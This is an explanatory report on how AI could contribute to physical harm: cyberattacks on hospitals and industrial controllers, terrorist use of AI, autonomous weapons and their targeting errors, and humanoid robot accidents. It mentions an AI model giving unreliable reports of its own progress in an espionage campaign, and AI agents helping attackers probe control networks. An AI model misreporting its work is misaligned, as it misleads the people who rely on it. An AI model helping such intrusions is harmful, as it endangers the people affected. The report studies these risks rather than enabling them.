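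Statistical studies can reveal deaths that no single investigation could prove. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared what happened to patients at American hospitals during ransomware attacks and at other times. They estimated that from 2016 to 2021 the attacks killed between 42 and 67 people covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. The estimate leaves out patients with other insurance, so the true total may be higher.

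People have therefore died because attacks cut off services, but the attackers in these cases were criminals who wanted money. In Düsseldorf, they had apparently meant to hit the university rather than its hospital, and they handed over the key to unlock the files when police told them they had hit a hospital. A terrorist group could attack a hospital on purpose and refuse to help. The November wave of fridge attacks came close to causing this kind of harm when it affected French blood banks, whose staff had to move some blood to other cold stores.

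Nobody is known to have caused mass casualties directly by hacking. An attacker would need to target a process that could kill many people nearby if it went wrong, and to defeat its safety equipment before anyone stepped in. The attack on the Saudi plant came closest, but it failed to defeat the safety equipment. Killing one person is easier. *Is Cyberterrorism a Real Threat?*, a later book chapter by Conway, cites a researcher who showed in 2011 that he could remotely switch off an insulin pump. The method therefore counts as demonstrated, but an attacker who has to find each victim's pump separately can't easily kill a crowd. By contrast, the gunmen who attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024 killed more than 130 people in one evening.

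### The steps that AI makes easier

Published accounts of the French investigation mention a Chinese-made scanning tool that searched the internet for fridge controllers, but no AI. The clearest real case of AI helping attackers try to reach industrial equipment comes from Mexico, where hackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against government agencies and industrial companies. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, the hackers used AI in most stages of the attack inside the victims' networks, including to choose which machines to try next. At one organisation, the AI identified an interface that led to the control network and suggested a way in, but the attempt failed.

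The strongest public evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones:

| What the attacker needs | Strongest evidence of AI doing it | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Observed in ordinary company networks, as in the PaperCut campaign | Patches and alert defenders |
| Passage to the control network | Demonstrated in AISI's undefended Cooling Tower simulation | Separated networks, which may require someone on site |
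| Knowledge of the process | At most demonstrated, in the same simulation | Details particular to each plant |
| Defeat of safety equipment | No public case | Independent controllers and mechanical devices |
| Lasting damage | No public case | Manual control, spare parts and repair crews |

Kaspersky's analysts expect the gap in process knowledge to close because industrial companies increasingly use AI models for engineering, and the analysts think these models will accumulate expertise that attackers can use. The models could plausibly supply general knowledge, such as how a turbine works, but the settings of a particular turbine are in its owner's files, which an attacker would have to steal first. Hackers did this in a recent campaign against American industrial controllers, copying the files that hold the controllers' programming. They also falsified the readings on operators' screens.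 An AI model could help an attacker understand such files faster, but it could not identify changes missing from the records, such as a valve that an engineer replaced last week.

An AI agent could probably repeat the French attack with little human help. The attack required finding a common type of exposed controller and changing its settings, and agents have already found and broken into hundreds of exposed print servers. A chemical disaster caused by an AI agent's hacking remains speculative, because nobody has shown that an agent, or even a skilled human team, can defeat a working plant's safety equipment and then cause a lethal release.

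### How terrorist groups use AI

Terrorist groups mostly use AI to do what they already did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, written for the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Subrahmanian (2026) does not expect AI to transform terrorism suddenly. He thinks it is more likely to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning.

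NDTV's *Al-Qaida And ISIS Are Using AI Very Differently. Here's How*, by a terrorism researcher who studied both movements' publications, reports that Islamic State supporters circulated a news bulletin after the Moscow attack in which an AI-generated presenter celebrated the killings. In June 2025, Islamic State's Afghan branch published a magazine article that called learning about AI a religious duty. It later stopped calling it a duty, reportedly after other jihadists mocked the claim, but kept the practical advice on deepfakes and surveillance. Al-Qaida has been more cautious and has debated what AI means for a war it expects to last generations.

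There is no well-documented public case of a terrorist group using AI to sabotage physical equipment. Researchers may have missed some attempts, however, because they can study a group's magazines far more easily than its failed or secret hacking. Even a known attack may be hard to attribute. In November 2014 someone sent custom malware to Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, a group of citizen journalists who reported on Islamic State's crimes. GNET's *ISIS's Current Cyber Ambitions* (2026) notes that investigators had only circumstantial evidence against Islamic State's supporters.

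Terrorists also don't have to develop their own tools. Two UN bodies warned in July 2026 that even groups with few resources can cheaply buy or rent malware and stolen data tools on the dark web, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Khủng bố trong kỷ nguyên AI*. But Europol, the EU's police agency, gave much the same warning in 2016, and no major terrorist cyberattack is known to have followed. So a lack of tools may not be what has held these groups back.

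### Why terrorists have preferred bombs

The United States Institute of Peace's *Cyberterrorism* observed that hackers often attacked infrastructure in the early 2000s too, but not on behalf of terrorists. Conway attributes this partly to terrorists' lack of skill. She cites research on 404 members of violent Islamist groups. Of the 178 whose field of study was known, only eight had trained in computing. Terrorists have failed even at simpler attacks, such as the car bombs that a group including medical doctors took to central London and Glasgow airport in 2007. A group could hire hackers, but they might be informers, and the group would have no way to judge how good they were.

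AI weakens this argument considerably. A group doesn't have to recruit an AI agent or trust it with the members' names. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the group also doesn't have to worry about a company closing its account. An agent also makes a group less dependent on a few specialists. Islamic State had at least two relatively skilled hackers, Junaid Hussain and Siful Haque Sujan, and drone strikes killed both in 2015.

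A group without hackers would still have difficulty judging an AI agent's competence. The hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign were experienced enough to check Claude's unreliable reports. A group without that experience might believe an agent's report that it controlled a power station when it had only entered a decoy set up by the defenders.

Conway (2014), in *Reality Check*, also argues that computer attacks cost vastly more than conventional ones such as car bombings, and that conventional attacks cause destruction far more readily. The cost argument is now weaker for attacks on company networks, because GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated one cheaply. An attack on a complex plant still has most of its old costs. Stuxnet's developers reportedly tested it on centrifuges like Iran's, and AI doesn't make centrifuges cheaper. AI also doesn't increase the damage an attacker can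 do by hacking a given target, such as a supermarket freezer that contains only food.

Conway also thinks that terrorists want spectacular moving images, like those of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A power cut produces few, and a terrorist who wants pictures of a ruined power station can get them more easily with explosives. Some hackers have found ways around this. A group calling itself Cyber Isnaad Front, which claimed to have sabotaged an Israeli food plant, used the company's printers to print threats and its office cameras to make a propaganda video. AI could generate footage of damage that never happened, but a group satisfied with fake damage has less reason to hack anything.

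Conway is most persuaded by the argument that people may mistake a computer attack for an accident. She writes that if terrorists had caused the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, it would have been "a spectacular failure", because people would have blamed a technical fault. The events of 2026 partly support her. The manager in Normandy at first thought that only his shop's freezers were heating up, and months after the fridges failed on American bases, the Pentagon still hadn't said whether an attack had caused the failures.

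However, nobody could mistake failures at 700 sites in one night for a coincidence. AI agents make such simultaneous attacks easier, as they did in the PaperCut campaign. Conway's argument is therefore weaker for attacks on many small targets than for an attack on one plant, where a group would have to convince the public that it was responsible.

In a later chapter, Conway makes the "yes" case on whether cyber-terrorism is a real threat. She accepts that no attack had yet met Denning's definition but considers one more likely than before. Islamic State had inspired supporters to carry out knife and vehicle attacks without direct orders. Conway suggests that it could inspire small computer attacks in the same way, and that the growing number of internet-connected devices would give supporters more targets. When she wrote this, those supporters still needed some hacking skill, but an AI agent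 could supply much of it.

The French attack required little skill, and there were many similar targets. The security company Forescout recorded almost 13,000 exposed refrigeration services across 99 countries. A terrorist group that wanted to spoil food could probably have done so before AI agents existed, so a lack of interest better explains the absence of such attacks than a lack of skill. Some groups do have a motive for attacks that would kill many people directly, but they lack the knowledge and access, and AI has not been shown to supply enough of either. AI probably adds most to the risk of attacks between these extremes, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, which could frighten the public and lead to deaths without the attackers having to get past a plant's safety equipment.

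## Weapons that pick their own targets

A hacker who wants to kill people has to find a machine that can do it and get past its safety equipment. A soldier has neither problem, because a soldier's weapon is built to kill and a commander sets the objective. People disagree about who chooses the targets of modern weapons and how often those choices are wrong.

With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches video from its camera and decides what to hit, whereas an autonomous weapon system chooses its own targets. The two can look identical from the ground. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. One test of whether a "killer robot" in a news story was autonomous is therefore whether anyone knew, before the strike, which object or person it was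 about to hit.

A drone that flies without a pilot is autonomous in this sense only if it also selects its own target. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 missiles, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that people entered before launch, so people chose the target. A weapon can also be autonomous without AI, since a simple sensor and a fixed rule can select a target.

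### From search to strike

An attack goes through six stages. The operator or the weapon searches an area, detects an object, and classifies it, for example as a truck or a tank. A person or a machine then selects it as the target. Finally, guidance steers the weapon to the target, and the warhead explodes.

Classifying an object is easy to confuse with selecting it as a target. Software that draws a box around a vehicle on a screen and labels it "tank" has only classified it. Someone still has to decide whether to attack that tank, because there may be several in view or it may already have been destroyed.

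| Stage | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with guidance for the last stretch | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person | Person | Machine, in an area people set |
| Detection | Person | Person, often with software's help | Machine |
| Classification | Person | Person, often with software's help | Machine, from a list people set |
| Selection | Person | Person | Machine |
| Guidance | Person | Machine, near the target | Machine |
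| Strike | Person | Machine, unless a person can still abort | Machine, unless a supervisor can still abort |

A person can control the weapon at three points. Before launch, they can limit where, when and what it may attack. When it selects a target, they can approve the choice. After that, they can call off the attack. Only approving the target keeps the choice of target with people. Approving a target and calling off an attack both usually need a working radio link.

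Many of the disputed weapons are loitering munitions, which circle over an area until there is a target, then dive into it and explode. The name describes only how they fly, so it covers both weapons that send video to an operator who picks the target and weapons that can pick the target themselves.

The choice of target can also pass from people to the machine during a flight, without any change in the software. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, no person has chosen the ones they attack, and some may not belong to the original formation.

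### When the radio link fails

CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most depend on a continuous radio link, which an enemy can jam and hills or distance can cut. A single small piloted drone also typically needs three to six people, including the pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who approves the attack.

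Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack if it loses the link to its pilot near the target. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view and marks it on the screen. The drone's software then follows the marked shape from one camera image to the next and steers towards it. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, worked much like this, with the operator giving up control only for the final dive.

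Here a person picks the target, and the machine chooses only how to attack it. But if the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even when a bus stops beside the marked truck.

Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, was closer to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could correct their course after losing the signal, and their software could identify and prioritise targets. If a person picks a row of parked bombers and the software picks one bomber from the row, the Pentagon would probably still call the weapon semi-autonomous, because its definition allows a person to select a specific group of targets instead of an individual one.

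Jamming is a good reason to automate the last few seconds of an attack, but a weaker reason to automate the choice of target. Both armies also fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which a radio jammer can't affect. Each drone still needs a pilot, and the cable limits where it can go. An army that wants to send hundreds of drones beyond the reach of its pilots has a stronger motive to let software choose the targets.

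### Radar hunters and defensive guns

Weapons that choose their own targets are older than today's AI. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy has been able to fly over an area, home in on enemy radar signals and destroy the radars without an operator selecting them. According to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Radars are unusually easy to classify because almost no civilian carries anything that broadcasts the same signal, but a weapon that recognises the signal can't identify who is standing next to the antenna.

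Warships have had automatic defensive guns for even longer. The US Navy's Phalanx detects and tracks an incoming missile by radar, then shoots at it. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in half a minute, so a crew that had to discuss each shot might be too late. The crew therefore switches the gun to automatic when it expects an attack, and monitors the gun while it operates.

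These weapons have fired at the wrong targets in combat. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. Machines have therefore already chosen targets in war, at least in the case of guns that defend ships against missiles.

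Requiring a person's approval doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had little time and no independent view of the aircraft, so they relied on that classification. They fired and killed both men on board.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a machine has hunted people concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that forces allied with the Libyan government used in 2020. A panel of experts described the drone in a 2021 report to the UN Security Council. Many journalists took the report to mean that a drone had killed a person autonomously for the first time.

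The experts wrote that drones had pursued supply convoys and retreating fighters. They called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said such weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. But they mentioned remotely piloted combat drones in the same sentence, so it is unclear which weapon made which attack. They did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone after choosing its own target.

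An attack without a data connection doesn't show that the drone chose its own target either, because a drone with terminal guidance can also attack without a connection after a person has marked the target. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Neither the report nor STM's denial establishes which mode the operators used. The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence that a machine chose human victims, but it shows that armies were already using drones that some experts thought capable of it.

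### Whether people still approve strikes in Ukraine

Sources disagree about whether autonomous weapons are being used in Ukraine. In November 2026 Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* reported that humans remained in control, "albeit very remotely", and WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* described AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. But Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign paper, says armies are already deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say drones that can strike independently have appeared in only a few cases.

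The strongest candidate is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine has examined many Russian weapons, but because it is fighting Russia, it also has an interest in how other countries see those weapons. Investigators can tell from wreckage that a drone had a camera, a powerful processor and no radio link, but it is much harder to tell whether somebody had picked the target before launch.

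The CSIS paper appears to contradict itself about the V2U. It states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but several pages later it states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Different definitions may explain part of the conflict. The paper uses "true" autonomy to mean that a machine receives a goal and then plans a route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon select and attack targets, so a drone that does this but navigates badly could meet the Pentagon's definition but not the paper's.

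AI weapons have probably selected and attacked vehicles or people by themselves in Ukraine. But no public account documents such an attack well enough to confirm that nobody chose the target, so the more cautious grade is "buildable". A flight record showing that the drone lost contact with its operator before the target came into view would be enough to change the grade.

Neither army publishes hit rates that outsiders can check. Hit rates also measure only how often a drone strikes what it aims at, not whether it aimed at a legitimate target, so a drone that aimed at an ambulance and hit it would count as a success.

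### Gaza and Sudan

Drones have killed many civilians in Sudan, but those deaths are not evidence that autonomous weapons were used. The UN says drones caused 80% of civilian deaths there in 2026, according to Alabama Public Radio. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes a weekend in which drone attacks reportedly killed at least 19 people, including ten children, and cites a Sudanese official's claim that a single drone attack in October killed more than 150. None of these accounts establishes who or what selected the victims. A person flying a drone remotely can kill civilians deliberately or carelessly, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent that.

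In Gaza, the main dispute is about software that recommends targets, not about weapons that select them. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a program called Lavender had marked thousands of Palestinian men as suspected fighters, and one said he spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. Israel's military said the program was only a database that helped analysts, who had to check each target themselves. If the officers' account is right, a person approved each strike but had little time to find an error.

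CSIS argues that command software should count as an autonomous weapon system if it can select a target and order an attack without a person. This makes sense because otherwise an army could keep a "human in the loop" at the drone's controls while a program decided what the drone should attack. A program that only recommends targets is still not an autonomous weapon under this definition, as long as a person makes a genuine decision about each one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) draws the same distinction for the AI targeting systems used in Ukraine and the Middle East.

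### How a 98% accurate weapon can be wrong two times in three

Suppose an autonomous weapon flies over a town and its camera passes over 10,000 people. Of these, 100 are lawful targets, such as enemy fighters. The weapon detects 95% of the lawful targets and misidentifies 2% of everyone else. These rates are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones:

- Correct selections: 95% of 100 is 95 people.
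- Wrong selections: 2% of 9,900 is 198 people.

The weapon selects 293 people, about two thirds of them wrongly. Its maker could still truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate, because it classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 people correctly.

The result is so bad because lawful targets are rare in the town. Even a small error rate produces many errors when it applies to 9,900 people. The same weapon does much better where most of the people are fighters:

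| Lawful targets among 10,000 people | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share of selections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

A test on a military range full of tanks and soldiers is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes the weapon would make in a town. For nine out of ten selections in the town to be correct, the weapon could misidentify only about one civilian in a thousand, a twentieth of the assumed rate.

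If a person checked every selection, caught nine out of ten errors and approved every lawful target, about 20 wrong selections would remain instead of 198. But 293 checks at 20 seconds each would take more than an hour and a half, and many of the people would have moved by then. A reviewer who sees only the image that misled the software may make the same mistake, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

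### The military case

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they keep working when the enemy jams the radio, react faster than people, and let a few soldiers control many drones. The argument about speed is sound for the defensive guns, which shoot at missiles. It is less persuasive for an attack on a house or a parked vehicle, where a person usually has time to check the target first.

Another argument for autonomous weapons is that robots keep soldiers out of danger. CSIS cites an American F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026. Rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. This is a strong argument for uncrewed aircraft, but a remotely piloted drone has no crew on board either, so the argument supports letting the machine choose the target only where remote control doesn't work.

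The United States also argues, in a working paper of 4 November 2026 quoted by Edwards, that appropriate use of autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians" compared with weapons that lack them. This is plausible for some functions. For example, a drone that follows a truck may be less likely than a shell to miss and hit the house next door. That gain comes from better guidance after a person has chosen the truck, so it doesn't show that software would be better than people at telling fighters from civilians. Neither supporters nor opponents can point to published field data on that question.

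### The Red Cross case

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, doubts that a machine can recognise when it must not attack. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are protected, even if they were lawful targets a minute earlier. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, fears that autonomous weapons will miss signs that a person would understand from context. For example, a drone may fail to distinguish a soldier crawling towards a rifle from a wounded soldier crawling away from a fire. Such mistakes would make some of the 95 "correct" selections in the calculation above unlawful too.

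Better sensors and more training data might weaken that objection, but they would not answer the ICRC's moral objection that a program should never make what Hinds calls "life-and-death decisions". More testing could therefore narrow the dispute but not end it. If an autonomous weapon turned out to kill fewer civilians, people who judge weapons only by civilian deaths would reject the moral objection, but people who think a victim is owed a human decision would still accept it.

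The ICRC also worries about accountability. Hinds says the commander remains responsible for making sure an attack is lawful, because nobody can hold a machine to account. This principle is easy to apply to a commander who knew the error rates and sent the weapon into the town anyway, since about 200 wrong selections were foreseeable. It is much harder to apply if the maker gave the commander misleading figures or the weapon behaved in a way nobody could have predicted.

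To address these concerns, ICRC (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and radars, and not a bridge or a house that becomes a military objective because of how someone uses it. These rules would probably permit the Harpy and the Phalanx, but they would forbid the weapon in the calculation, however accurate it became.

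### American policy

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons, although journalists often report that it requires a human in the loop. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own.

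The directive requires tests against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for input. Senior officials must approve most such weapons twice, before formal development and before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

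The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. Anyone citing the directive should therefore check the version's date.

Other documents suggest where the policy is going. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished targeting manual, approved in April, that includes a future role for AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that people stay in the loop for critical decisions. That response is about current systems, so it is consistent with the manual's description of future ones.

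Rules also depend on staff to apply them. In October the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. These findings suggest that the Pentagon is adopting AI faster than it is hiring people to check it. The survey doesn't measure how safe American autonomous weapons are, because the ten projects include surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some are at an early stage.

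### The Geneva conference

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted to start negotiating rules. The United States proposed five more years of work on non-binding guidelines. It argued that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and that countries could update voluntary rules more quickly as the technology changed. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and later to the wording of the agreement.

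The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the text directs states to "elaborate" the instrument rather than negotiate it, and that Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Deen's headline calls this a dead end. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, says a binding treaty is still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The text does allow for one, but the countries that weakened it can also block whatever the experts recommend.

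Reports of how many countries want a treaty vary because they count different things. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that support a binding instrument, and The News International's *'Killer robots'* puts the number that backed adopting binding rules soon at around 100. Supporters are a majority on any of these counts, but they don't include the United States, Russia or Israel, which make many of these weapons.

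The supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as countries did in the 1990s when slow talks on landmines led them to draw up the Ottawa Convention outside the UN process. The United States never ratified it, but eventually stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty on autonomous weapons could put similar pressure on countries that refuse to join. It would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count mines, but an army could make a piloted drone autonomous by changing its software.

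### Terrorists and criminals

Armed groups already kill people with drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from cheap quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In August 2018, drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a military parade in Caracas, but he was unhurt. A drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in January 2024. Mexican drug cartels have used drones to drop explosives on rivals and the police.

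Non-state attackers have therefore already used drones, but in the best-known cases they appear to have steered the drone or given it a fixed destination. There is no well-documented case of a terrorist or criminal group using a weapon that selected its own victims. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, told Alabama Public Radio that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build such weapons. If she is right, something other than lack of access has prevented such attacks.

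A better explanation is that most groups haven't needed autonomy. Someone attacking one target with one drone can fly the drone by hand, and a crowd at a market has no jammer to block the control signal. Autonomy would help a group that wanted to launch dozens of drones with only a few pilots, or to attack a place where the police block radio signals. As more airports and stadiums install jammers, groups will have more reason to want drones that work without a radio link.

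The difficulties that worry armies would matter less to terrorists. A lawful army has to reject a weapon that misidentifies two out of three people, but a group that doesn't care whom it kills in a crowd could use much less accurate software. The group would still have to obtain explosives and test the drones without being arrested, and either step can expose a plot before the attack. An autonomous drone attack by a terrorist group is feasible, and it requires fewer unproven steps than a lethal cyberattack on a chemical plant.

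### What "Slaughterbots" got right

Much of the public's idea of these weapons comes from "Slaughterbots", a short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in 2017. In the film, palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and fire a small explosive charge into their heads. Unidentified attackers use swarms of them to kill politicians and then students, chosen based on their social media activity.

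The film was right that small, cheap drones would become important weapons and that software would learn to recognise targets from a drone's camera. Nine years later, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attributes most of the year's casualties in Ukraine to drones, according to Deen. The film also realistically shows drones with no goals of their own. People choose whom to kill, and the drones search for them.

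Face recognition, tiny drones and small explosive charges all exist, but nobody has publicly shown a swarm that combines them to hunt named people, as in the film. A drone that fits in a hand can carry only a small battery, which has to power the motors, camera and processor. It would also need a clear view of a moving person's face. The film's victims have almost no defence, but people in Ukraine hang nets over roads, jam signals and shoot drones down. Someone could build such a swarm, but they would have to solve several engineering problems at once.

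The film also assumes that attackers want particular victims, but some would settle for a category of people. WGCU mentions the possibility of a swarm programmed to kill everyone wearing a red sweater or carrying a poster. Software can pick out a red sweater from much further away than a face, and the attackers wouldn't need to know anybody's name.

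## Robots run by general-purpose AI

Unlike armed drones, civilian robots are built for jobs such as welding cars or carrying boxes. They can hurt people only by accident, when somebody hostile has taken control of them, or when their own software produces a harmful action that nobody asked for. Public worry centres on humanoids, which have arms and usually legs, and which companies increasingly run with AI models related to chatbots. Humanoids are too new to have much of a safety record, so the best evidence on how robots hurt people comes from the industrial machines that factories have used for decades.

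### Deaths and injuries from industrial robots

The first American killed by a robot died at a car plant in 1979, when a robotic arm that retrieved parts struck him. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 more deaths, about 1.6 a year, in a national census of workplace deaths. In 32 cases, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor.

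These deaths typically happen when someone enters a robot's cage without switching the robot off, and it carries out its next programmed movement. In one case investigators examined, a worker was removing debris from an automatic forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker.

Each period of five or six years had seven to nine deaths, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot therefore probably fell, though worldwide installations only roughly indicate how many robots Americans worked beside. Layne may also have missed some deaths, because the census has no code for robots and he had to search written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless".

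Injuries are much more common than deaths, and most are minor. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,076 claims. About 85% involved a week or less off work, and one led to a death benefit. The count includes a broad range of injuries. A fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, and in 202 cases the robot was switched off. Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, which the researchers attribute partly to better safety standards.

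The kind of serious injury depends on the type of robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports made to the US workplace safety agency from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly cut off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators from 2009 to 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

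Robots have accidentally harmed people, but rarely and mostly in factories. Humanoid robots could make such accidents more common and spread them beyond factories, because their makers want them to work outside safety cages and do many different jobs.

### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model generates a robot's movements from camera images and a spoken or written instruction, whereas a traditional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed.

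When someone tells a kitchen robot to put a cup in the sink, the software divides the camera image into small patches and converts the patches and the words into lists of numbers. An AI model uses these numbers to calculate the next movement, such as shifting the hand two centimetres to the left while opening the fingers. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early model of this kind from 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and treated each step like a word, so it produced movements the way a chatbot produces text. Many newer models produce a short stretch of smooth movement at a time. A faster control program converts the result into commands for the motors and, on a legged robot, keeps the machine upright. The cameras then take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the sink.

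Developers train these models largely on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. The model learns which movements usually followed a given scene and instruction. It doesn't contain a separate rule against hitting people. If few recordings included toddlers, the developers can't be sure what the robot will do when one walks up to it. Engineers therefore add separate safety systems that stop the robot when a sensor detects a person too close.

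Some robots use two models. A language model breaks a request into steps, such as "pick up the cup", and a vision-language-action model carries out each one. If the second model produces only movements, it can't refuse a request in words as the language model can. Testing whether the language model refuses harmful orders is therefore little evidence of how the second model would respond to them.

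Robots are still unreliable in unfamiliar places. In a 2025 contest run by Stanford researchers, the winning program earned only 26% of the available points on 50 household activities in a simulated home. Long tasks are especially hard because a robot that completes each step 95% of the time will finish a ten-step task only about 60% of the time. In factories, reflections and dust can disrupt a robot's perception, and continuous operation wears out components, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Robot hands are also clumsy with small or soft objects, and most humanoids run for only a few hours on a battery charge.

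Few humanoids are in use. China says it has developed more than 400 models, over half of the world's total, but a model may exist only as a few prototypes. In June 2026, its government launched a programme to build the capacity to deploy about 10,000 humanoids by the end of the year. Factories worldwide installed about 40 times that number of industrial robots in 2017.

These weaknesses make a humanoid a poor tool for an attack, but they also make accidents more likely, because a robot that misjudges where a cup is can also misjudge where a child is. For now, one solution is to keep people away from the robots. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that the American company Agility has humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

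### Humanoids that kicked people

Videos of humanoids hitting or kicking people spread widely in 2026. At an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, a humanoid performing martial arts kicked a child. Officials said the child was not badly hurt, and the show stopped at once, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל*. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), apparently describing the same event, reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". That may well be true. The mistake was to let a child come within reach of a robot repeating a martial arts routine, because it will kick whoever is standing there.

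Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes two further incidents. In China, a humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The robot finished with what looked like a bow, which suggests that it was running a prepared sequence.

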